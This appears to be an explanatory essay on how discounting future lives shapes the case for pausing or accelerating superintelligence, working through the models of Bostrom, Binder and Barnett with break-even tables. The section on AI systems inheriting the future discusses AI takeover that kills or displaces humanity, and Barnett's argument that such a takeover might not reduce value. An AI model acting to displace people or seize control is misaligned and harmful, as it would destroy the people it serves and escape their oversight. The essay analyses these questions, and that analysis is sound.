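# Discounting future lives in the debate over pausing or accelerating advanced AI

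## The trade-off between a year of delay and a lower risk of catastrophe

Discounting future lives means giving a person's life less weight in a decision because that person will live later. Economists have argued about this for about a century, lately most often over climate policy, and it is now part of the debate over artificial intelligence too. Very capable AI might cure most diseases, but it might also kill everyone. Two people can agree on the odds of each outcome and still give opposite advice on how fast to build it, because one counts people who might live in later centuries and the other counts mainly people alive today.

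In this debate, "accelerating" means bringing forward the date at which somebody deploys AI far more capable than today's, and "pausing" means delaying it. Slowing development therefore counts as a pause, even if work never stops. Sam Altman, head of the AI developer OpenAI, expects progress to stay rapid but thinks "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, went further on 30 November 2026 and asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

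More than a thousand AI workers signed an open letter in 2026 asking for regulation to "pace the frontier", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Amodei set out a plan for slower development in a September essay. By contrast, Barnett (2026) argued in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* for going faster for the sake of the billions of people now alive. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) warned in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause now would probably mean never building advanced AI.

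Most of these writers have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats its deployment as a single event, a "launch", while granting that it may be a long series of releases. This simplification lets one number, the launch risk (P), stand for the probability that deploying advanced AI at a given date ends in existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. People who want to wait expect safety research to lower P in the meantime.

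### What a year of delay costs

People would keep dying of ordinary causes during a delay. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, which UN figures support. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which reproduces the UN's 2024 population projections, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. That is 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which now includes data for 2025, gives a slightly higher 63 million for that year, or about 0.77%. The figures for both years are projections because the UN's estimates end in 2023, and Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) lists the next update for July 2027. The UN projects that deaths will rise to about 123 million a year by 2100 as the population ages.

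AI could prevent only some of these deaths, and not immediately. Bostrom notes that most people who die today die of old age or other medical conditions, so better medicine could in principle prevent a large share of deaths. But he doubts that even systems close to superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to get through clinical trials and then spread around the world. Even with a slow roll-out, if a year's pause delays the whole medical timetable by a year, it adds a year's worth of preventable deaths, which occur later, when the treatments would otherwise have arrived.

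Barnett's estimate of the death toll from a decade of delay is too high by roughly half. He writes that the delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing among people whom AI might have saved. But ten years at the 2025 rate come to 630 million deaths from all causes, including those no medicine could prevent, and the gradual rise in annual deaths would add only tens of millions. His argument would be much the same with 600 million, but the debate relies heavily on these numbers, so they should be accurate.

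Deaths are the easiest harm from delay to count. A year of waiting also postpones whatever AI would do for incomes and quality of life, and leaves humanity exposed for another year to other threats, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

### Pure time preference

How much all of this matters compared with the risk of losing the future depends first on how one weighs time. Pure time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which one discounts a benefit only because it comes later. People often confuse it with other reasons for discounting that have nothing to do with impatience.

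One of those reasons is growth in wealth. A hundred dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so if our grandchildren will be richer than we are, a hundred dollars does less good in their hands. Economists put the two together in a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = ρ + γg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With growth of 2%, γ of 1 and ρ of 1%, the discount rate is 3%, and two thirds of it comes from growth. Growth justifies discounting money because extra consumption is worth less to richer people, but it doesn't make saving a richer person's life matter less. The 3% rate that a finance ministry applies to roads and bridges therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to lives.

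The chance of dying first is another such reason. Someone might take a holiday this year rather than in twenty years because she may be dead by then. Bostrom leaves this out of ρ because his models already include the chance of dying and would otherwise count it twice. Unpredictability is a separate reason. Barnett gives little weight to effects billions of years away because he thinks nobody can foresee them, and he says explicitly that impatience is not his reason. A person with no pure time preference could agree with him.

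When ρ is the only discount applied, even small values greatly reduce the weight of distant lives. A life t years away has a weight of e^(−ρt). At 1% a year, a life 100 years away counts for about 37% of a life now. At 3%, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, it counts for about 5%. If the population stayed constant forever and ρ were 3%, all future lives together would count for as much as about 33 years of present ones (1/ρ), and people living more than a century from now would make up a twentieth of that total. If ρ were zero, the total would keep growing for as long as humanity lasted.

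### Whose lives count

A discount rate determines how much later lives count, but not whether some lives count at all. On the person-affecting view, we judge a choice by its effects on particular people, here those now alive, so preventing possible people from existing is not in itself a loss. On this view, a couple who decide against a third child harm no child, because the child never exists. On the impersonal view, all well-being counts, including that of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. A health service that took this view would count the whole life of each child born through fertility treatment as a benefit of the treatment, in addition to the benefits to the parents.

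Extinction is terrible on either view, but the loss is far larger on an impersonal one. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the early deaths of 8.2 billion people, nearly all of whom would have died within a century anyway if medicine did not improve much. On an impersonal view, it also includes everyone who would have lived after them. Existential risk therefore dominates the impersonal calculation, while ordinary mortality carries much more weight in the person-affecting one.

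Counting only people now alive is awkward when a pause lasts for years. Ritchie and Mathieu give 132 million births for 2025. At that rate, after a ten-year pause, some 1.3 billion people would be alive whom today's person-affecting calculation had left out, and they would have as much interest in the launch going well as anyone else.

One can also combine the impersonal view with a discount rate. At 3%, the people of the year 3000 count in principle, but each has less than a trillionth of the weight of a person today. That comes close to leaving them out, so an impersonal thinker with a high ρ may agree with people who ignore future generations.

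### Break-even risk reduction

Suppose launch risk today is 10%, and a year's delay would cut it to 9%. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1.1% (91/90). The relative gain matters here, rather than the one-percentage-point increase, because everything that comes after launch depends on the launch being safe.

Against this gain stands the cost of the year. Call it c, the fraction by which a year's delay shrinks the value of what a safe launch would bring. Waiting is worthwhile if

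(1 − P after the year) × (1 − c) > (1 − P now)

If a year of delay reduces the value of a safe launch by a small fraction c, the delay is worthwhile when the relative increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than roughly c. The break-even risk reduction is the increase in that chance needed to offset the loss from a year of delay.

| How one values the future | Cost of the year (c) | Break-even risk reduction, starting from P = 10% | If P falls to 9% |
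|---|---|---|---|
| The whole future, discounted at 3% | about 3% | 2.8 percentage points | launch now |
| The share of living people who die | about 0.76% | 0.7 points | wait |
| A very long future, undiscounted | almost nothing | almost nothing | wait |

The 3% in the top row equals the discount rate because everything good that follows the launch arrives a year later and so counts for 3% less. This assumes that the year before launch has little value compared with a year after it. If life after the launch were only slightly better than life now, the loss from delay would be less than 3%.

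The middle row is easier to understand in numbers of people. If AI is launched now, on average 90% of 8.2 billion people survive, which is 7.38 billion. If the launch is a year later, 62 million people die in the meantime, but on average 91% of the rest survive, which is 7.41 billion. Waiting saves about 26 million more lives on average, even on the generous assumption that a launch today would have saved all 62 million.

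In another respect, 0.76% understates the risk of death during a year of delay, and the conclusion for people now alive is sensitive to the rate used. Their yearly death rate will rise as they age, since no newborns join the group. Bostrom assumes an average remaining life of 40 years and a constant yearly chance of death, which implies a rate of about 2.5% a year. At that rate, the risk of dying during the year exceeds the 1.1% benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so the advice changes to launching now. The lower rate seems better for the coming year alone, and the higher one for a typical year in the remaining lives of today's population.

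Without discounting, a year's delay forfeits only about a billionth of the future if civilisation could last a billion years. The main drawback of waiting is then the background extinction hazard (h), the yearly chance that something other than the AI launch destroys humanity. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives the rule that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the relative gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds h. If h were 0.1%, a year that brought a relative gain of 1.1% would have a benefit eleven times the expected loss.

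The gain is relative, so cutting risk by one percentage point matters more when the starting risk is high. A fall from 90% to 89% raises the chance of a safe launch from 10% to 11%, a gain of a tenth, so even somebody who discounts the future at 3% should wait. The gain also shrinks with each year of waiting if launch risk keeps falling by a tenth of its current value, from 10% to 9% to 8.1% and so on. The second year improves the chance of a safe launch by about 1.0% and the fourth by 0.79%. The fifth would add only 0.70%, less than the 0.76% loss in lives from waiting, so somebody using the middle row would launch after four years, at a risk of about 6.6%.

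Two of Barnett's own judgments fit this arithmetic well. He would accept a year's delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay to cut it by one point. The first trade reduces risk by ten points per year of delay, and the second by a tenth of a point. The break-even figure lies between them, at about 0.7 points for someone who counts the deaths of living people and starts from a 10% risk. But if one also counts a very long future without discounting it, the second trade is well worth accepting too, provided that the background hazard is small and the lower risk actually preserves that future.

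These choices lead to four positions. People who take the impersonal view and reject pure time preference will accept long delays for small cuts in launch risk, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Those who count only people now alive will often launch early even at a high risk, because nearly all of those people will otherwise die within decades, as Bostrom argues in 2026. Economists who follow Charles Jones imagine a planner who weighs extinction against faster growth and longer lives, and the planner's answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Others give their descendants some weight, but not so much that the number of possible future people alone decides the question.

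## The case for delay when future lives count in full

Much of the impersonal case for a long delay comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper on space settlement that barely touches on AI. *Astronomical Waste* estimates how much humanity loses while it lacks the technology to settle other star systems. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety first, even though the loss was so large that it looked like an argument for hurrying.

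### The lives that each second of delay forgoes

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each person lives for about a century, a century's delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

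Bostrom also gives a lower figure for anyone who doubts that a simulated person is a person. He supposes that 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, or 10^23 in the whole supercluster. Each second of delay would then mean more than 10^13 fewer lives, over a thousand times the present population of the world. Bostrom cares only that the number is huge, not which estimate is used.

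The argument also depends on some ethical assumptions. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because any civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably arrange decent conditions. One person's welfare must not count for less because many other people are also happy, or because of when it occurs. He doesn't require welfare to consist of pleasure, and he thinks someone who values friendship, noble character or human flourishing should regret the loss just as much.

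Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying technological development. Many writers now use it for the value that extinction would destroy, as the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* points out. The difference matters here because losses from delay are a reason to hurry, whereas the risk of extinction is a reason to be careful.

### One percentage point for ten million years

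Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

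He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a settled universe would produce the same value, v, in every year until a date T years from now. If humanity starts D years late, it gets T − D of those years, so the expected value of the future is

(1 − P) × v × (T − D)

Now suppose the delay also cuts P by one percentage point. It breaks even when

D/T = 0.01 / (1 − P + 0.01)

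where P is the risk before the cut. If T is a billion years and P is 10%, D comes to about 11 million years. Starting from 50%, it is nearly 20 million. The smallest possible answer is 10 million, for a cut from 1% to zero, and a future of several billion years would multiply all of these figures. So Bostrom's claim holds at any starting risk, given his assumptions.

The value v cancels out because delay and catastrophe both destroy shares of the same total. The trade between speed and safety is therefore the same whether settled galaxies would support 10^13 new lives a second or 10^29. These enormous numbers explain why an impersonal thinker would put the far future ahead of the present. Safety comes ahead of speed because the future is long, and a discount rate drastically shortens the part of it that counts.

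With pure time preference at rate ρ, the break-even delay becomes

D = ln[(1 − P + 0.01) / (1 − P)] / ρ

as long as 1/ρ is much shorter than the life of the galaxies. The table applies this to a cut in risk from 10% to 9%, with a future of a billion years. It leaves out the value of the years spent waiting. The figures are arithmetic on these assumptions and don't come from Bostrom.

| Pure time preference (ρ), per year | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
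|---|---|
| 3% | about 4 months |
| 1% | about 13 months |
| 0.1% | 11 years |
| 0.001% | 1,100 years |
| one billionth | 7 million years |
| zero | 11 million years |

At a discount rate (ρ) of 1% a year, which many economists would consider modest, the acceptable delay shrinks from ten million years to little more than one. It stays in the millions only if ρ is around a billionth a year, which is effectively zero.

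Bostrom allows for some time-discounting earlier, when he argues that the loss from delay is enormous. The allowance is reasonable there. If settlement began 10,000 years from now, an annual rate of 0.1% would give each life about 1/22,000 of its full weight, and the total for 10^29 lives a second would still be astronomical. But the same rate cuts the acceptable delay to 11 years. At 1%, all the lives that followed settlement would together count for less than one life today. Bostrom adds in a footnote that utilitarians usually reject discounting on principle, though the possibility of affecting infinitely many people might force them to compromise.

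### Bostrom's 2003 advice for a person-affecting utilitarian

The same paper considers utilitarians who feel obliged only to people who exist or will exist. Bostrom argues that in practice this view hardly includes future generations, though it seems to. Any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm meet which eggs, and so which people come into existence. Almost nobody in later centuries is then better or worse off because of what we do now, since they would otherwise never have existed, so the calculation depends mostly on people now alive.

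A person-affecting utilitarian's priorities depend on whether anyone alive now could live to see other galaxies settled. If that chance is negligible, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or some 240 billion years of life. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He thinks a person-affecting utilitarian should consider preventing extinction very important, but he sees no general answer to where she should direct her efforts.

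But he thinks putting the chance below 1% would be overconfident, given how badly people have forecast technology. Medicine might halt ageing within the lifetime of people now alive, and they might then live for billions of subjective years. He isn't sure how much that would be worth to one person. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, and those benefits needn't fade the way the pleasure of extra money does.

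On these assumptions, living people would miss out on enormous benefits if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Bostrom therefore argues that person-affecting utilitarians should put more emphasis on speed and weigh one danger against the other, whereas total utilitarians should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. His 2026 paper works out that balance for AI and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. In a footnote, he still summarises the 2003 result as showing that very long delays can be optimal from an impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk. He had already sketched the case for an early launch in 2003, for people who hold person-affecting views, so the 2026 paper doesn't retract his earlier position.

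### When to stop waiting

If future lives are not discounted, waiting ten million years would be justified to gain one percentage point of safety. The best waiting time is far shorter, because safety research would remove nearly all the risk long before then. Suppose launch risk starts at 50% and falls by about 10% of its current value each year (r = 0.105). After roughly 170 years, it would be about one in a hundred million. Another year of research would then preserve less than a billionth of the future's expected value, while the delay would lose about a billionth. At that point, even someone with no time preference and no other risks to worry about should launch.

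Other dangers bring the date much closer. Binder calculates how much closer in his 2021 model, which is the source of the earlier rule that waiting is worthwhile while the relative gain in safety exceeds the background hazard. He assumes that humanity can build superintelligence whenever it chooses. A successful launch ends all other threats and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while a failed one means extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance of success, and success counts equally whether it comes early or late. A positive discount rate would change the result.

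The chance that humanity survives the background hazard for t years is e^(−ht). If launch risk falls exponentially, its value at that point is P = p0 × e^(−rt). The overall chance of success is therefore

W = e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

Waiting slightly longer has two effects on this chance. The background hazard reduces it at a rate proportional to h(1 − P), because humanity might die out before a launch that would have succeeded. Safety progress raises it at a rate proportional to rP. Waiting pays as long as rP is larger, and the time to launch comes when

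rP = h(1 − P), or P = h/(h + r)

In other words, humanity should launch once the odds of catastrophe have fallen to h:r. The starting risk p0 affects how long that takes, but not how much risk to accept.

Binder illustrates the rule with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and launch risk that falls by 10% a year. With r = 0.105, the risk cutoff is 0.001/0.106, or about 0.94%. The waiting time, ln(p0/0.0094)/r, is about 38 years if launch risk starts at 50% and about 22 years if it starts at 10%. The next table, also calculated from the formula for W, shows the effect of launching earlier or later.

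| Years waited | Chance of success if p0 = 50% | Chance of success if p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | 97% |
| 38 | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. If launch risk starts at 50%, the first ten years of a 38-year delay add 32 percentage points to the chance of success, while the last eighteen add about three. Delay becomes worse than launching today after 105 years if the starting risk is 10%, and after about 690 years if it is 50%. A constant hazard will eventually destroy humanity, so Binder concludes that we should always launch at some point, however dangerous the launch is.

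The result depends on h and r, and nobody knows either of them well. If launch risk fell by 1% a year, the cutoff would rise to about 9%, and somebody starting from a 10% risk would wait less than ten years. If it fell by 0.1% a year, the same as the background hazard, the cutoff would be 50%. So a person who counts all future lives in full should still launch quickly if safety research is barely reducing launch risk and other dangers are real.

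Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government that put its yearly chance of destruction at 1% would accept a launch risk of 8.7%, over nine times the cutoff for humanity as a whole. He infers that publishing a safety technique could increase the total danger if it made launching attractive to such a government while the risk was still too high for everyone else. But in his model, ordinary safety progress would eventually bring the risk down to 8.7%, and the government would launch then anyway. The technique would do harm only if the government would otherwise have lost its chance by waiting, perhaps because a more careful developer launched first.

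Even for someone with no time preference, the background hazard works much like a discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends the argument about the chance of dying first from individuals to humanity. Parents who care about their children are partly hedged against their own deaths, because their children will live on, but extinction removes that hedge. If h is 0.1%, a safe launch a year from now is worth 0.1% less than an equally safe launch today, because humanity may not be there to carry it out. Cutting launch risk from 10% to 9% then justifies a delay of 11 years, as it would with a discount rate of 0.1%, rather than Bostrom's millions of years.

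The case for delay is also weaker if dangers continue after the launch. Harris, in *Summary*, reports an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the overall level of risk is high. If every century is dangerous, humanity can expect only a few more after surviving this one. With a hazard of 0.1% a year after launch, for example, it could expect about 1,000 further years. At today's population and 80 years per life, that means roughly 100 billion future lives, so each percentage point of launch risk would put about a billion of them at stake in expectation. That number is enormous, but it no longer far outweighs everything that happens to people now alive.

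Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that safety should be utilitarians' overriding concern, but it does little to help the case for speed. In Binder's model, the only reason to launch is that success ends the other dangers. If AI left those dangers unchanged, that reason would disappear, and the case for an early launch would depend on how much it improved people's lives.

### If AI systems inherited the future

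This case for delay treats a failed launch as the end of everything valuable. Barnett objected in 2025 that an AI takeover probably wouldn't be. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could still settle them. Barnett compares this to one generation replacing another, since everyone who used to be in charge dies in that case too.

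His argument needs four premises:

1. A utilitarian counts the well-being of all sentient beings and gives humans no extra weight for being human.
2. AI systems that took over would keep a complex civilisation going.
3. A large number of those systems would have experiences or preferences that matter morally.
4. Nobody has good evidence that their civilisation would contain less value than ours.

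The first of these is standard utilitarianism, and *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay, likewise starts from the idea that conscious beings matter on that view. If all four premises hold, a takeover would be terrible for people alive at the time, but on average it would not reduce the impersonal total. Delay would then bring no astronomical benefit, and the decision would have to rest on the interests of living people. Barnett concedes that one could argue consistently for delay on utilitarian grounds, for instance by claiming that AI systems would feel nothing or would suffer horribly. He objects that hardly anybody does, and that the usual case relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

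Several commenters on Barnett's post doubted that AI systems would have the kind of experiences or preferences that matter. One wrote that we can be fairly confident humans have them, but that the question is open for AI, as it is for a thermostat or a plant. Another cited the researcher Nate Soares, who expects that an AI takeover would most likely lead to a future with little or no conscious experience. Barnett answered that conscious AI is likely under functionalism, a mainstream theory that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of. He also expects economic pressure to make AI systems more like persons.

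Barnett added that the arguments for AI risk themselves assume systems with preferences, so his critics can't easily deny that such systems will exist. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can be dangerous by pursuing goals effectively, whether or not it feels anything. One can therefore believe in the danger and still doubt that the system's existence has any value. This objection has less force against Barnett's own view than against most people's, because he leans towards a form of utilitarianism that counts preferences rather than feelings.

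Other critics expected AI systems to fill the universe with things humans don't care about. Barnett asked whose values they had in mind, since people disagree and every generation leaves the world to successors who want different things. He also expects human training data to shape what AI systems value. The critics replied that children share genes and a culture with their parents, so children's values stay much closer to ours than an AI's would.

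One participant made what seems the best point in the discussion, that an AI that seized control by violence would be a poor sample of the successors people might choose, given time and care. This is a reason to expect less value from a takeover, and it doesn't depend on any fondness for humans. A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gave a reason to expect more from a human future than people's ordinary selfishness suggests. If 10% of people wanted vast computing power for altruistic ends and the other 90% mostly cared about status, the altruists could buy it from the rest.

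Barnett's general answer is that we don't know whether AI values would turn out better or worse than ours. If they turned out better, a delay meant to keep AI in line with human interests would make the future worse. One commenter replied that this ignorance is itself a reason to wait until researchers can find out what AI systems value. Barnett rejected waiting as a default, and he is right that nobody can guarantee good use of the extra time. But people could still hand the future to AI after a delay, and they couldn't take it back once they had lost control. Unless a pause became permanent, this favours waiting, even if AI and human values are equally likely to turn out better.

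Some commenters accepted Barnett's charge. One said he valued a continuing human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that a preference utilitarian can defend this preference, because living people overwhelmingly want humanity to continue and AI systems that haven't been built have no preferences. On this view, a couple who decide to have a baby instead of getting a robot do not wrong the robot.

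Barnett replied that people's spending shows how limited this preference is, since they save little for anyone beyond their own children. The commenter answered that nobody expects personal savings to affect humanity's survival, so spending reveals little about how much people want it. Barnett also imagined a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a century of utopia and is then painlessly replaced by sentient aliens. In the other, they endure two hellish years and are then replaced by other humans. He expects most people to choose the century, and they probably would, but the choice is so lopsided that it shows only that there are limits to what people would sacrifice for the survival of the species.

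The preferences of living people still give a reason for delay, but a much weaker one than Bostrom's. A preference held by 8.2 billion people counts only as much as those people do. It can't replace the 10^29 lives a second in his argument, because those lives counted in their own right, not because anybody wanted them to exist.

Barnett's argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which has to be almost exactly true. Let a be the value of an AI-run future as a share of a human-run one, averaged over our uncertainty. In Binder's model, a failed launch then destroys only a fraction 1 − a of the future's value, and the risk cutoff rises to h/[(h + r)(1 − a)]. The figures below use the same h and r as before and assume that every failed launch leaves an AI civilisation behind, while other disasters leave nothing.

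| Value of an AI-run future (a) | Risk cutoff | Wait if p0 = 50% | Wait if p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 38 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 1.9% | 31 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 9.4% | 16 years | about 7 months |
| 99% | 94% | none | none |

The case for delay can hold even if an AI takeover would leave behind a civilisation of some value. If an AI civilisation were half as good as a human one, the recommended wait would fall by less than seven years. Only near-equal value would remove the case for delay, and whether it does depends on the background hazard. With no hazard and a billion years ahead, somebody who thought an AI-run future 99% as good as ours should still accept a delay of about 100,000 years to cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point. Barnett rejects this reasoning because he thinks acting on such slight and fragile differences would lead to paralysis. His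 objection may be sensible, but it applies to undiscounted expected value in general, even when the successors are human.

For those who accept parity, the choice depends on the lives of people now alive, and Barnett thinks these favour speed unless the risk is high. He considers acceleration more pragmatic for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%, and grants that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction likely. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, but about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, die during it. If AI could have saved them, the pause exposes the average person to an 8.3% chance of dying in order to remove a 1% chance. The commenter he was answering agreed that a pause is not worthwhile if future lives count for nothing and it cuts risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a real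 pause to cut risk by considerably more.

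## The case for speed when only people now alive count

Barnett's example compares a pause of fixed length with no pause at all. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the most life to look forward to. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane matters, such as whether we live in a simulation. He warns in the online version that the impersonal analysis he postponed may never appear.

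When readers objected to counting only people now alive, Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that a complicated subject is easier to study one part at a time.

### Surgery and the 97% cutoff

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to surgery for advanced heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics sometimes make, because a player who refuses to pull the trigger goes home unharmed, while a patient who refuses the operation is still in danger. Without surgery, the patient's risk on any one day is small, but it adds up. Surgery is far more dangerous on the day, but those who survive it can expect many healthy years. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom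 writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

His simplest model compares launching today with never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence ended ageing, everybody might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability P raises life expectancy as long as

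(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

so the risk cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The cutoff is this high because the calculation assumes that a safe launch would give people 1,400 more years of life on average. If AI had no effect on ageing and added only 20 years, the cutoff would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Uncertainty about whether AI would end ageing lowers the cutoff much less. Suppose a safe launch has a one in ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise adds 20 years. Average remaining life is then 194 years, and the cutoff is still 79%.

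A small chance of a very long life carries so much weight because the model assigns the thousandth extra year the same value as the first. Few people value years this way, and Bostrom points out that hardly anybody would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He allows for this in a later model by valuing a life of x years at x^0.74. This corresponds to a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate in health economics of how quickly extra years lose value, which is separate from the curvature of utility in consumption. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify a 50% risk of death.

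The table applies this curvature to the choice between launching now and never launching. The 97% and 33% are Bostrom's own figures, and the others are calculated from his assumptions.

| What a safe launch brings | Cutoff if all years count equally | Cutoff with a curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% |
| One chance in ten of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 62% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% |

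Even the lowest of these cutoffs is above the launch risk many people expect. But comparing launching now with never launching leaves out the option most supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later, once it is safer.

### The best launch date

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. Each person has a yearly chance of dying of m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a safe one. Launch risk starts at p0 and falls at rate r while humanity waits. For a launch after t years, a person can expect to live

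(1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch is safe, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, consider what she gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Safety progress raises the chance of a safe launch at a rate of rP, where P is the risk at the time. She also lives a little longer before the launch, and a year of that is worth m1, or 1/1,400 of what a safe launch would bring. Against these gains, she may die while waiting and miss a launch that would have succeeded, which costs her m0(1 − P). The gains and the loss balance when

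P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

This is the launch threshold. If the risk starts above it, the time until the risk has fallen that far is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The threshold closely resembles Binder's h/(h + r), but with a person's own death replacing humanity's extinction. If safety improves by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. Binder's cutoff was 0.94% with a background hazard of 0.1%. The first threshold is about 20 times as high because, on these figures, a person is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct.

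A launch risk that starts at 50% would take 9.4 years to fall to the 19% threshold. If the risk starts at 10%, it is already below the threshold, so the best launch date is today. The next table, calculated from the formula for expected years, shows how many of those years would be lost by launching earlier or later.

| Years waited | Share of today's people still alive | Expected years of life if p0 = 50% | Expected years of life if p0 = 10% |
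|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 700 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 88% | 875 | 1,167 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 910 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 61% | 813 | 855 |
| 40 | 37% | 537 | 540 |

If the risk starts at 50%, waiting nine years adds 210 years to life expectancy, even though a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. Even a 20-year wait is better than none. So under this model, a person who thinks launch risk is high should want a substantial pause purely for her own sake.

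### Fast and slow safety progress

People who expect safety research to go very well and people who expect it to make no progress both have reason to launch fairly soon. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
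| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

When safety progress is very slow, people die during a year of waiting and the risk hardly falls. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, someone who starts from a 50% risk should launch at once. When progress is very fast, she should insist on a much lower risk, but research brings the risk down to that level within a few years. The wait is longest, at just under ten years, when risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

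Waits of several decades occur only when the starting risk is very high and falls slowly. One of these waits is wrong in Bostrom's table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he lists 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

### The yearly death rate

The thresholds so far assume a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the current rate of 0.76%. But a constant 0.76% would be too low for an ageing group, and would imply that the average person has about 130 years left.

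The choice matters because the threshold depends on people's risk of dying around the time of the decision, not on their life expectancy. If two groups both have 40 years left on average, the one whose deaths come mostly in later decades would lose less by waiting now.

A rough compromise is a death rate that starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year as the group gets older. People still have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, but more of the deaths come late. The next table compares the three versions, again with risk falling by 10% a year.

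| Yearly death rate before launch | Launch threshold | Wait if p0 = 50% | Wait if p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years | none |
| 0.76%, rising with age | 6% today, about 11% in 15 years | 15 years | about 3.5 years |
| Constant 0.76% | 6% | 20 years | about 4.7 years |

With a more realistic death rate, the best choice at a starting risk of 10% changes from launching at once to waiting about three and a half years. Launching at once would still lose little, since the wait adds only ten years to a life expectancy of 1,260. At a starting risk of 50%, waiting 15 years instead of nine adds 37 years to life expectancy. Living people still have reason to launch within a couple of decades, but much less reason to hurry now than they would with a constant death rate of 2.5%.

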